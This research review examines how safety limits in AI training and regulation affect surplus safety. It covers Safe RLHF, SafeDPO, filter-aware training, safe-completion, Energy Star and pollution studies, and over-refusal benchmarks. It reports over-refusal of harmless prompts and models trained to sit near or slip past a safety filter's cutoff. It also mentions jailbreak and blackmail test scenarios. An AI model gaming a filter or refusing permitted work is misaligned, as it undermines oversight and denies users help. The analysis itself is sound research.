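Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from small batches of responses. The estimate is noisy, so a model that appears to be at the limit may be over it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, present a method called HC-RLHF that deals with this in two steps. During training, it requires

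average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit on cost and K is a positive number that makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic. After training, it runs the model on prompts held back for the purpose and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

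Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of the method returning a model over the limit is no higher than a chosen level, which they set at 10%. The proof assumes that the average cost in the final test is normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the data, which stops being true if users start rewording harmful requests to get around the model's training.

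The final test has 4,000 prompts, so a model needs an average cost only about 0.02 standard deviations below the limit to pass. The training constraint requires a much larger margin, because most of K comes from the small size of the training batches. K is about 0.97 for the 32 responses on each processor and about 0.5 for the 128 responses on all four processors. A model that just satisfies the training constraint therefore ends up roughly 25 to 50 times further inside the limit than the test requires.

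The algorithm still trades surplus safety for helpfulness, because its objective doesn't reward safety beyond the pessimistic limit. Chittepu and colleagues could move that limit by changing K, and they chose the scaling factors in K because these balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

The main check of the guarantee was 30 runs of HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 training examples and a limit of zero. All 30 models passed the final test, so the option to return no model was never needed. They were also within the limit on a much larger set of prompts. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 independent runs, but these runs weren't fully independent because they drew their examples from the same data.

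Chittepu and colleagues compared the two methods at different limits on Llama 3.2-3B, with one run each.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | within limit | within limit | within limit | over | over |
| HC-RLHF | within limit | within limit | within limit | within limit | within limit |

Safe RLHF's failures at −9 and −12 are what we would expect if the method brings a model right up to the limit and sometimes leaves it on the wrong side. They could also have happened because the model was still getting safer when training ended. HC-RLHF's results at least show that a model of this size can reach those limits.

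If safety follows the limit, models trained with a limit of 0 should have a much higher average cost than those trained with −12. But the results only show whether each model passed. The HC-RLHF model with a limit of 0 would have passed with an average cost of either −1 or −13.

The limit of zero is also less meaningful here than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, without the safe-or-harmful labels. Rankings determine the differences between costs, but adding ten to every cost would leave the rankings unchanged. A cost of zero therefore doesn't necessarily mark the point at which people start calling a response harmful.

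The more pessimistic method, HC-RLHF, also produced more helpful models. GPT-4o mini compared responses from the two Llama models to 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF model's response more helpful on 55% of prompts and the Safe RLHF model's on 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. If both methods faced the same tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, the stricter limit should reduce helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues regard the constraint as the key difference between the methods, but HC-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's learning algorithm, and a better algorithm could improve both scores.

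### A limit on every response

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the stricter rule that no single response may cost more than zero. They show that the best model under this rule has a simple form. It gives harmful responses a probability of zero. It gives each safe response a probability proportional to

(its probability in the starting model) × exp(r/β),

where r is the response's helpfulness and β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. The cost of a safe response doesn't appear in the formula. A barely safe response and an extremely safe one get the same probability if they are equally helpful and equally likely in the starting model. Apart from the pull of the starting model, this is a safety gate followed by a helpfulness ranking.

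SafeDPO reaches this target by editing the training data. Each example contains two responses, one of which people found more helpful. If the more helpful response is safe, the example stays as it is. If it is harmful and the other is safe, SafeDPO reverses the ranking so the model learns to prefer the safe one. If both are harmful, SafeDPO drops the example.

Kim and colleagues trained models from five starting points and report their average costs, using a cost model on which zero separates safe from harmful. Helpfulness is on a scale where 0 is the score of a model before safety training and 10 is the score of one trained only for helpfulness.

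| Model size (billions of parameters) | Helpfulness | Average cost | Responses within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.40 | −6.30 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 4.43 | −6.07 | 95.5% |
| 7 | 4.86 | −5.92 | 97.2% |
| 8 | 4.29 | −6.44 | 97.9% |
| 13 | 7.60 | −5.57 | 97.0% |

These models' average cost is about six units below zero, but the limit applies to each response, and 2% to 5% of responses still exceed it. If the 7-billion-parameter model's costs followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be about 3.1, and the average would have to be nearly six units below zero for 97% of responses to stay under the limit. Much of the apparent surplus safety is therefore needed to allow for variation between responses.

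The models could in theory reduce the variation and keep most responses just under zero. But SafeDPO's training data only label each response as safe or harmful, without giving its distance from the boundary, which makes it hard to train a model to stay close to it. This is an exception to the prediction, similar to the case of a developer who doesn't know the cutoff.

The surplus safety had a drawback. Kim and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

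| Training method | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 14.5% | 0% |
| Helpfulness only, using examples whose preferred response is safe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO refused harmless prompts, in full or in part, almost four times as often as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict limit, which makes the model cautious whenever a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. The first row also shows that training for helpfulness alone makes these models very unsafe, so a safety limit constrains them.

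In the second row, the researchers applied a safety gate to the training examples instead of the model's responses. They kept only pairs in which people had preferred a safe response, then trained for helpfulness. The resulting model was still unsafe because the filter removed the cases from which it could have learned that a helpful but harmful response is worse than a safe one.

The cost results also fit the idea of a frontier, because ranking the five models by helpfulness exactly reverses their ranking by safety, as measured by average cost. If helpfulness and safety were unrelated, an exact reversal would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the models differ in starting point and size, so they don't trace any one developer's frontier.

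### Training against a filter

Companies often put a separate safety filter between a model and its users. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a model to get its responses past such a filter tends to push them close to the filter's cutoff, where the filter cannot judge them with confidence. Small errors by the filter then let harmful responses through and block harmless ones.

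Their theorem explains why the system's value is lowest at the cutoff. Let t be the filter's score for how harmful a response looks. Suppose that as t rises, showing the response becomes less valuable and blocking it becomes more valuable, and that the two values are equal at the cutoff. The system takes the better option at every score, so its value is lowest at the cutoff and never falls as t moves away in either direction.

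For example, suppose t is the true probability that a response is harmful, and the filter scores 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. When t is 10%, showing the response scores 0.8 on average, because that decision is correct nine times out of ten. When t is 90%, blocking it scores the same. When t is 50%, showing and blocking both average 0.

Ball and Haupt therefore train models with the reward

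u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a helpfulness score and 0.5 is the cutoff. They call the method Boundary Guidance. Unlike a gate, it pays for surplus safety, because a safe response earns more the further it is below the cutoff. GPT-4.1 then judged the responses that got past the filter, with helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked response received the lowest score on both scales.

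| Model | Helpfulness before and after | Harmfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 → 2.26 | 0.27 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 → 2.66 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 → 2.71 | 0.14 → 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models, and the changes in helpfulness for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were not statistically significant. Rewarding distance from the cutoff evidently made these two models safer with little or no overall loss of helpfulness. But on the harmful prompts alone, helpfulness fell by 0.18 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for Qwen2.5-14B.

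Ball and Haupt assume, but don't measure, that responses would otherwise have crowded around the cutoff. They compare their trained models with the same models before training, behind the same filter. They don't train a model only to pass the filter, and they don't show how scores are distributed around 0.5. Crowding probably also depends on how the reward is defined. A model has no reason to go beyond the cutoff if it earns one point for passing and nothing for failing, but it does if it earns more as t falls.

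One weakness of the theorem is that it treats a clearly harmful response as a good outcome because the filter can easily block it. But a user gains nothing from a blocked response. If blocking is always worth zero, a response at 90% is no better than one at 50%, yet the reward |t − 0.5| is still higher at 90%.

Ball and Haupt encountered a version of this problem. In one variant, they rewarded the model for giving more obviously harmful responses to unsafe prompts, so that the filter could catch them more easily. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number of blocked responses rose from 88 to 360, but the filter still missed some harmful ones. Average harmfulness rose from 0.19 to 0.29, and helpfulness fell to 2.48.

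A model can also exceed the safety cutoff by too much. When the researchers removed the helpfulness reward u and rewarded only distance from the cutoff, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. The larger models lost no helpfulness by GPT-4.1's scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored Qwen2.5-7B at 3.03 before training and 2.79 after. The quality of the filter also mattered. With the smaller filter ShieldGemma-2B and no helpfulness reward, Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

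### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's safe-completion training seems at first to be a counterexample to the prediction. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward that penalises responses for violating the company's safety policies, more heavily for more severe violations, and otherwise depends on helpfulness. This is close to a gate followed by a helpfulness ranking. Yet OpenAI reports that this method improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training a model to refuse harmful requests, and that the remaining unsafe responses were less severe.

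The older method trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. That works badly when the same information could be used for a fireworks display or a bomb. When asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off pyrotechnic charges, OpenAI's o3 treated the request as harmless and gave the full specification. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, withheld the figures, pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to write a checklist of questions for suppliers.

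The new method moves the frontier by giving the model more options. In an invented example, suppose full answers to ambiguous requests score 4 for helpfulness and are safe 70% of the time, while refusals score 1 and are always safe. A model that answers half the requests and refuses the rest averages 2.5 for helpfulness and 85% for safety. A partial answer that scores 3 and is safe 97% of the time beats both averages. This kind of improvement is compatible with the prediction, which concerns a developer already on the frontier.

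On requests that the old model refused, partial answers have already lowered safety from 100% to 97%. If the developer's cutoff is 95%, safety can drift down another two points as the developer makes the answers a little more detailed.

The graded penalty gives the model a reason to keep its violations mild, but it doesn't apply once a response complies with the policy, when only helpfulness counts. Milder failures are therefore consistent with drift toward the policy boundary as well as with caution. If most answers lie close to the boundary, most violations will be slight.

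OpenAI favours caution as the explanation, saying that the training makes models more conservative with risky content even when they comply. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to know how close the safe answers came to breaking a rule, but a safety score of 1 or 0 doesn't measure this. o3 and GPT-5 also differ in much more than their safety training, although OpenAI found advantages in controlled experiments too.

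### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test for drift directly with existing tools. They would start with a model that is safer than every limit under study requires, because a model that starts out unsafe can only show the gate raising safety. They would train copies of that model with different limits but the same cost model, then report each copy's final average cost, final λ and helpfulness. If the prediction is right, each copy's average cost should rise to its limit. Training some copies for longer would show whether any remaining safety surplus is stable or just hasn't disappeared yet.

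The choice of judge could easily distort the results of such an experiment. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the methods Kim and colleagues compared. Five human annotators, looking at responses to 100 prompts, scored its helpfulness at 0.499, against 0.868 for the model before safety training, and its safety at 0.943, against 0.43. The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of helpfulness, but Kim and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4 favours safer responses when judging helpfulness. A judge with that bias would understate how much helpfulness a model gained by giving up safety.

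The experiments are also limited by model size, since the largest model apart from OpenAI's models and Llama 2 has 14 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, which would flatten the frontier and reduce the gain from giving up surplus. They may also be better at finding responses just inside the limit.

None of these algorithms trains a model against a competitor, but adding one might change less than it seems. In the derivation, competition lowers safety by outweighing a developer's own concern for surplus safety, and an algorithm that maximises helpfulness under a safety limit already gives no weight to that surplus. An algorithm whose reward includes surplus safety, as in Boundary Guidance, would be a more informative test. Researchers could use it to train one model alongside a second that is rewarded only for helpfulness, give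 a bonus to whichever model users prefer, and measure how large the bonus must be before the first model's surplus safety disappears.

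## How firms and schools respond to pass marks

A training algorithm gives up surplus safety because researchers programmed it to maximise something else. A company or a school might behave differently because it has customers, inspectors and a reputation to consider. Economists have studied pass marks in several fields where they can observe hundreds or thousands of products, pupils or factories.

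### How economists detect a response to a cutoff

To detect bunching, economists compare the number of scores near a cutoff with the number they would expect without the cutoff. They sort the scores into narrow bins and count the scores in each. Then they fit a smooth curve to the counts far from the cutoff and use it to estimate what the counts near the cutoff would otherwise be. The excess is the observed count just on the passing side minus the estimate.

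The table shows two invented industries with a cutoff of 95.

| Score | Products expected without a cutoff | Industry 1 | Industry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 105 | 75 | 105 |
| 94 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 95 | 95 | 185 | 185 |
| 96 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 97 | 85 | 85 | 45 |
| 98 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

Both industries have an excess of 90 products at 95, which is nearly double the expected number. In Industry 1 the missing products are below the cutoff, so firms raised the scores of products that would have failed. The missing products in Industry 2 are above the cutoff, so firms lowered the scores of products that would have passed by more. Only Industry 2 shows drift to the margin, and a researcher who looked only at the spike could not tell the two industries apart.

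The smooth curve is a guess at how scores would be distributed without the cutoff, and a different curve gives a different excess. Firms may also aim for a round number like 95 whatever the rule is. A change in the cutoff from 95 to 97 helps with both problems, because the old distribution provides a comparison and firms that only wanted a round number wouldn't move to 97.

### Lowest price, technically acceptable

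One US government purchasing method closely resembles a safety gate followed by a helpfulness ranking. Officials first judge whether each bid is acceptable on quality, then buy from the acceptable bidder with the lowest price. They may not rank the bids on quality or trade quality against price. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, sets out the method in *15.101-2 Lowest price technically acceptable source selection process*.

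Suppose an agency must buy the cheapest radio whose battery lasts at least eight hours. One company offers a ten-hour radio for $105 and another offers an eight-hour radio for $100. The agency has to buy the eight-hour radio, even if two more hours would be worth $20 to the people carrying it. A company that understands this rule won't offer the ten-hour radio, as Asker and Cantillon's auction theorem assumes.

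Congress evidently saw this danger, and a 2018 law restricts when civilian agencies may use the method. An agency must expect "no, or minimal, value" from a proposal that exceeds the minimum requirements. It must also be able to describe those requirements clearly and completely, and to evaluate the bids with little or no subjective judgement. It must be confident that a closer look at the bids wouldn't reveal other valuable features, and that the lowest price reflects the full cost, including operation and support. The official in charge must record why the method is justified. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2021), the notice that put the law into effect, the aim was to avoid the method where it would deny the government the benefits of trading cost against technical quality.

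The condition has so far survived a rewrite of the whole regulation. The rewritten model text, *FAR Overhaul*, moves it to a new section but still requires that exceeding the minimum bring "no, or minimal, value". Agencies apply the model text through formal deviations from the old regulation. The Commerce Department's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025), for example, adopted all the rewritten parts, effective 15 January 2026. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies have adopted such deviations. The council in charge published its proposed permanent replacement for this part on 18 September 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. Because the condition comes from a statute, the council can't abolish it by itself.

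The military has a separate statute with almost the same condition, as DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* shows.

This condition separates harmless uses of a gate from harmful ones quite well. The 100-millisecond limit for an image classifier would meet it, but a chatbot's safety cutoff usually wouldn't, because reducing harmful answers is still valuable after the chatbot passes. The requirement to describe the minimum completely would be another obstacle, since no tester can list every harmful request in advance. Civilian agencies must also avoid the method as far as practicable for purchases that are mainly cybersecurity services, health care services or personal protective equipment, where barely meeting the minimum can leave someone hurt.

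There is little evidence on the quality of what agencies bought using the method. The federal contract database didn't start recording how agencies selected the winner until 2020, so it can't show whether purchases improved after the 2018 law. Agencies also don't have to publish their reasons for using the method. One respondent to the proposed rule asked that the reasons be published, but the regulators declined because the statute didn't require it.

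Another respondent expected the restrictions to make purchases of information technology slower and more expensive without improving quality. A third complained that when companies bid on a sample list of supplies, they offered unrealistically low prices for the listed items, then charged much more for items the government added later. Bidders who do this use the same trick as developers who train a model on the questions in its safety test. The Federal Register gives no figures for either respondent's claim.

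The regulation also offers an alternative in *Subpart 15.1*, a tradeoff process that lets an agency pay more for a better proposal if the benefits merit the extra cost. The agency has to document why. This is close to a weighted score, with the weights left partly to judgement. The regulation's rewritten text also describes a second alternative that reverses the gate and the ranking. Officials rank the bids on quality, then go down the list until they reach one with a fair and reasonable price.

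The reversed method encourages companies to offer extra quality, but not a lower price than required. A company that expects to rank first on quality has good reason to charge the most that officials will still call reasonable. The equivalent for AI models would be a minimum level of helpfulness followed by a safety ranking, and developers would then reduce helpfulness to the minimum, probably by refusing more requests. Because competitors give up any surplus on the pass-or-fail criterion, a buyer should use that test for the criterion where a surplus is less valuable.

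### Refrigerators and the Energy Star label

The best evidence on how firms design products around a cutoff comes from refrigerators. Energy Star is a voluntary label that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives to products that use clearly less energy than the law allows. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) measures how far below the legal maximum each model's reported electricity use was, for models on sale in the United States between 2003 and 2011. The label required a saving of 10% until January 2004, 15% until April 2008, and 20% after that.

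Most refrigerator models just met either the legal minimum standard or the Energy Star requirement, and few exceeded the latter. Individual manufacturers tended to sell both kinds, so the pattern didn't arise from some companies specialising in efficient refrigerators and others in cheap ones.

The clusters also moved when the requirement changed. The EPA usually announces a new requirement a year before it takes effect. Manufacturers introduced models that met the new requirement in the year it was announced, and after it took effect they dropped the models that had lost the label. A preference for round numbers can't explain this, because 10%, 15% and 20% are all round. The speed of the response suggests that manufacturers already knew how to build more efficient refrigerators but hadn't thought them worth selling. Here a higher cutoff did bring higher quality, as predicted. The EPA never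 lowered the requirement in these years, so the data don't show whether efficiency would have fallen if it had.

Manufacturers had some reason to exceed the Energy Star requirement, because a mandatory label, EnergyGuide, shows each refrigerator's estimated running cost, and careful buyers can use it to spot the more efficient models. But many buyers look only for the Energy Star label, and many others ignore energy use altogether. Houde cites his earlier estimate that buyers would pay between $16 and $75 for the Energy Star label, depending on their income and the statistical model. Those who rely on the label would pay far more than the energy savings are worth. A manufacturer therefore earns a lot by qualifying for the label but little more by exceeding the requirement by a wide margin.

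Houde estimated what the label was worth to sellers by using the change in April 2008, when 1,193 of the 2,752 models at one large retailer lost it although the refrigerators themselves stayed the same. Their list prices fell by about 2% to 6% compared with other models, and the prices customers paid fell by about 1% to 3%. The result for prices paid is fragile, because it was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the analysis when he left out models that had never had the label.

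The missing surplus has two other possible explanations. Manufacturers may hold back improvements so that the EPA doesn't raise the requirement, which Houde mentions but doesn't test. Or further savings may be expensive. The fast response to each new requirement suggests that small improvements aren't expensive, but large ones still could be.

The refrigerators that earned the label also tended to have more features. Of those that met the 20% requirement, 25% had a stainless steel finish and 71% had an ice maker, compared with 9% and 40% of those that never earned the label. They were also somewhat larger, yet used about 18% less electricity on average. Manufacturers seem to have combined the label with features that richer customers wanted. So efficiency and quality can be positively related across products even if every manufacturer only just meets the requirement. Similarly, the best-funded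 AI developers may lead on both safety and helpfulness even if none of them makes its models safer than the gate requires.

Energy Star thus improved real quality up to the requirement, and firms mostly stopped there. Measurement also affected which products qualified. For most of the programme's history, manufacturers only had to send the EPA a list of products that had qualified in their own tests. In 2010 a few refrigerators lost the label because a flawed test procedure had understated their electricity use. The EPA introduced independent testing the same year, after government auditors found that it certified products too easily.

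In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, Houde argues more generally that a pass-or-fail label can crowd out high quality when firms have market power. The label helps buyers who find detailed information hard to use, but it reduces firms' reward for greatly exceeding the requirement.

### Cars and classrooms

Refrigerator makers redesigned whole product lines, but carmakers can respond to a cutoff with smaller adjustments. The US gas guzzler tax starts at $1,000 for cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon and rises in steps at lower ratings. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found that carmakers adjusted their fuel economy ratings precisely enough to land just on the better side of such steps.

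These cars are like the products in Industry 1 because their makers moved them up across a line. Engineers can raise a rating by a tenth of a mile per gallon by changing the car or by preparing it more carefully for the test, and the bunching looks the same either way. So the study is good evidence that firms can aim at a cutoff, but weaker evidence about the cars' real quality. It also doesn't show that carmakers made efficient cars worse.

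Schools can influence their pupils' scores by choosing whom to help. Suppose a school's rating depends on how many pupils score at least 50, and an hour of extra teaching raises a pupil's score by one point. A teacher with ten spare hours and three pupils, at 20, 45 and 80, can get one more pupil to 50 by spending five hours on the one at 45. The pupil at 20 would need 30 hours, and the pupil at 80 has already passed.

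In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago after two reforms, a local one in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002. They compared pupils tested under the new rules with pupils who had similar earlier scores but took the same test before it carried such consequences. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils made no gains, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

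There was no clear sign that the strongest pupils' scores fell, as they should have if schools had fully traded away their surplus. Teachers appear to have given extra effort to pupils near the pass mark without taking much from those far above it. Two plausible reasons are that strong pupils learn a good deal without extra help and that their parents would complain if they got less attention.

If a regulator counted how many categories of harm a model passed, with a cutoff of 95% in each, a developer would gain most by working on the categories at 93% or 94%. It would have an incentive to neglect a category at 60%, which would be like the weak pupil who needs 30 hours. A single score doesn't create this incentive, and requiring a pass in every category would remove it.

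### Factories that pollute less than the law allows

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from pollution control. Many factories discharge much less than their permits allow, year after year, although treating waste is expensive and they get no reward under the permit for the difference. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), James Shimshack and Michael Ward found that when regulators fined an American pulp or paper mill, other mills already within their discharge limits often reduced their discharges further. Mills that had broken the rules often went well beyond what the law required.

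This makes sense because a mill can't set its discharges exactly. They vary with the weather, the raw materials and equipment failures, so the mill needs a buffer below its limit to avoid fines, like the one a developer keeps against a noisy test. Unlike the developer, though, the mill has to allow for variation in its true discharges, not only in the measurement of them.

The buffer also depends on the expected penalty for a violation. Suppose the limit is 100 units a month and discharges vary around their average with a standard deviation of 15. Lowering the average by one unit costs $1,000 a month, and a month above the limit leads to an expected fine of $200,000. The mill minimises its total expected cost with an average of about 73 units, and exceeds the limit in about 3% of months. If the managers raise their estimate of the expected fine to $400,000 after a fine elsewhere, the best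 average falls to about 67, so the mill cuts its discharges by another 7% even though it was already complying in about 97% of months.

Inspections matter in the same way, because the expected fine is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects the violation and acts on it. So a regulator can raise surplus without changing the limit by convincing firms that it will enforce the limit.

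Shimshack and Ward's other explanation is joint production, where one process affects several pollutants at once. Suppose a mill discharges 200 units of each of two pollutants before treatment, and the limit for each is 100. Each step of treatment removes 10 units of the first and 16 of the second. The mill needs ten steps to bring the first pollutant down to 100, which leaves the second at 40, or 60 units below its limit. If the mill treated less, it would break the limit on the first.

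The limit on the second pollutant therefore isn't binding, so the surplus doesn't contradict the prediction, even though it is large and lasts as long as the two limits do. Similarly, training an AI model to refuse questions about biological weapons might also make it more careful about poisons, so its score on poisons could stay far above the cutoff without the developer intending it. The surplus would last only until the developer found a way to train for the two separately.

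Over-compliance in these mills is more than a measurement artifact, and it refutes the claim that firms always end up exactly at the line. But the response to fines suggests that much of the surplus depends on enforcement rather than goodwill. A mill that kept its discharges low out of concern for the river would have had little reason to change them when a regulator fined somebody else.

### What carries over to AI models

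The difference between refrigerators and paper mills probably matters most for AI. A refrigerator's electricity use is fixed by its design, so the manufacturer can measure it before deciding what to sell. Once the refrigerator has its label, an extra point of efficiency gives the company little protection. A paper mill has to stay within its limit every month, under conditions it doesn't fully control, and is penalized when it fails.

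AI developers are in a similar position to refrigerator makers if they only have to pass a test before release. They are closer to mills if regulators or courts hold them responsible for what their models do in use, because users keep finding new requests and some will lead to harm. The evidence from these fields therefore suggests that penalties for harm in use would preserve more surplus safety than a stricter certificate. The effect of those penalties depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the model, which may be harder than measuring a mill's discharge.

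As predicted, firms in the field studies improved until they reached a pass mark and then stopped, and schools concentrated on pupils who were close to passing. None of the studies clearly shows the other predicted effect, a firm well above a new mark deliberately making its products worse. That may be because physical products can be expensive to make worse as well as better. A manufacturer with an efficient compressor design saves little by going back to the old one. An AI developer that retrains a model every few months faces the choice again each time, so it could move down toward the mark more easily, but this is inferred from how the products differ and the studies did not measure it.

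Bunching would be hard to detect among AI models because each bin would hold so few. Finding 130 refrigerators in a bin expected to hold 100 would be very unlikely by chance, but a bin expected to hold one AI model would hold three or more about 8% of the time without any bunching. Many AI models are also variants of one another, so 50 models provide much less independent evidence than 50 refrigerators from different product lines.

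The studies also rely on a public cutoff. The gas guzzler tax and the Energy Star requirement apply to every manufacturer, whereas many AI developers set their own safety cutoffs and don't publish them. Suppose five developers have cutoffs of 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98%, and each releases a model that scores exactly at its cutoff. The five scores would be evenly spread, even though every developer had given up its entire surplus above the cutoff. A smooth distribution is evidence against the prediction only when the developers face the same gate.

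Trade-offs are also easier to measure in these fields. An engineer can estimate how much better insulation adds to the price of a refrigerator, and an economist can then check whether just meeting the standard was profitable. Usually only a model's developer could know how much helpfulness the model would gain from one point less safety, and the developer may not have run the experiment. It is more practical to follow one developer's models from release to release, using the same test and a cutoff that the developer announced beforehand.

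## What the records of released AI models show

AI companies publish some of their safety test results but few of their cutoffs. Outside researchers have tested dozens of models side by side. The prediction assumes that a developer at the cutoff can make its model more helpful by making it less safe, and the researchers' results are evidence about whether that is true.

### Is there a trade-off at the margin?

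Over-refusal is the easiest kind of unhelpfulness to compare with safety, because researchers can count refusals of harmless and harmful requests in the same way. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) counted both for 32 models from eight families. They used a model with few safety restrictions to write harmful requests and turn each into similar-looking harmless ones, such as a question about legitimate ways to protect assets from discovery. Three other models then voted on which rewritten requests were harmless. The collection includes about 1,000 especially difficult harmless requests and 600 harmful ones.

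Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two refusal rates put the models in the same order. Cui and colleagues concluded that most models gain safety by over-refusing. But they built the difficult set from harmless requests that several large models had refused, so cautious models may look worse on it than they would with ordinary users.

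Newer results are quite different. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones was −0.03. A strong trade-off would have made it clearly negative. The table gives their results for five models on OR-Bench's requests.

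| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

These results are compatible with the predicted trade-off, which only has to hold on the frontier, where improving one measure means worsening the other. Most models aren't on the frontier. Qwen does better than Llama and Airavata on both measures, so the developers of those two could have improved both at once. Among Qwen, Falcon and DeepSeek, the models that refuse fewer harmless requests give more unsafe answers to harmful ones. Qwen's refusal rate is 8.7 percentage points lower than Falcon's, and its unsafe answer rate is only 0.16 points higher. DeepSeek's refusal rate is 0.5 points lower than Qwen's, but its unsafe answer rate is 29.6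 points higher.

These models come from different developers, so they don't trace any one developer's frontier, but they suggest that the gain from giving up safety depends heavily on where a developer starts. A developer in Falcon's position could avoid many refusals by giving up very little safety. One in Qwen's position would avoid almost no additional refusals by giving up more, so reducing refusals would give it little reason to drift.

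Experiments on a single model are better evidence about the margin, because the training method stays the same. Cui and colleagues gave four models a standing instruction to be both helpful and safe. With the instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful requests and around 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral-large refused around 20% more of the harmful requests and around 10% more of the harmless ones, so its helpfulness fell much less for each additional harmful request it refused.

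*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several patterns of internal activity that lead a model to refuse requests, which researchers can strengthen by any amount. When they strengthened these patterns, the model refused more harmful and more harmless requests. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed at high ones, so the first increases in caution mostly stopped harmful answers, while later increases mostly stopped harmless ones. The frontier in the derivation has the same shape, since each added point of safety reduces helpfulness by more than the last.

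Standing instructions and internal steering are crude tools, and a company can do better by retraining its model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to decide whether a request is safe before reasoning about the answer. The trained models refused most harmful requests and relatively few of 500 ordinary ones, though over-refusal was still noticeable in some settings. Better methods therefore seem to reduce the trade-off but not eliminate it.

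### What a safety score measures

A gate creates a trade-off only if its test measures something that conflicts with helpfulness. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this by running four safety tests for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

One of the tests, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and say whether each is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records were unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score is

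F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

This beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. With a cutoff of 0.65, the program would pass and some of those models would fail. A helpfulness ranking would catch a chatbot that refuses everything, but it might miss this problem because a model that judges other agents badly can still be very useful to its own users.

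R-Judge F1 also tends to rise with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam for AI models (rank correlation 0.76). On a test like R-Judge, a developer who works only on capability will probably gain safety points as well, so the safety gate may never constrain that developer.

Other safety scores show different patterns. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, had a correlation of only 0.08 with knowledge among 21 models. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. That correlation was −0.44 among 21 models but weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues added newer ones. Either figure could be partly due to chance.

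Low capability can also make a model score well on safety. AgentHarm, another of the tests, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a good score. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, at 0.89 out of 1, yet it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. If its developer made it more competent, its AgentHarm score could fall even if it became no less cautious.

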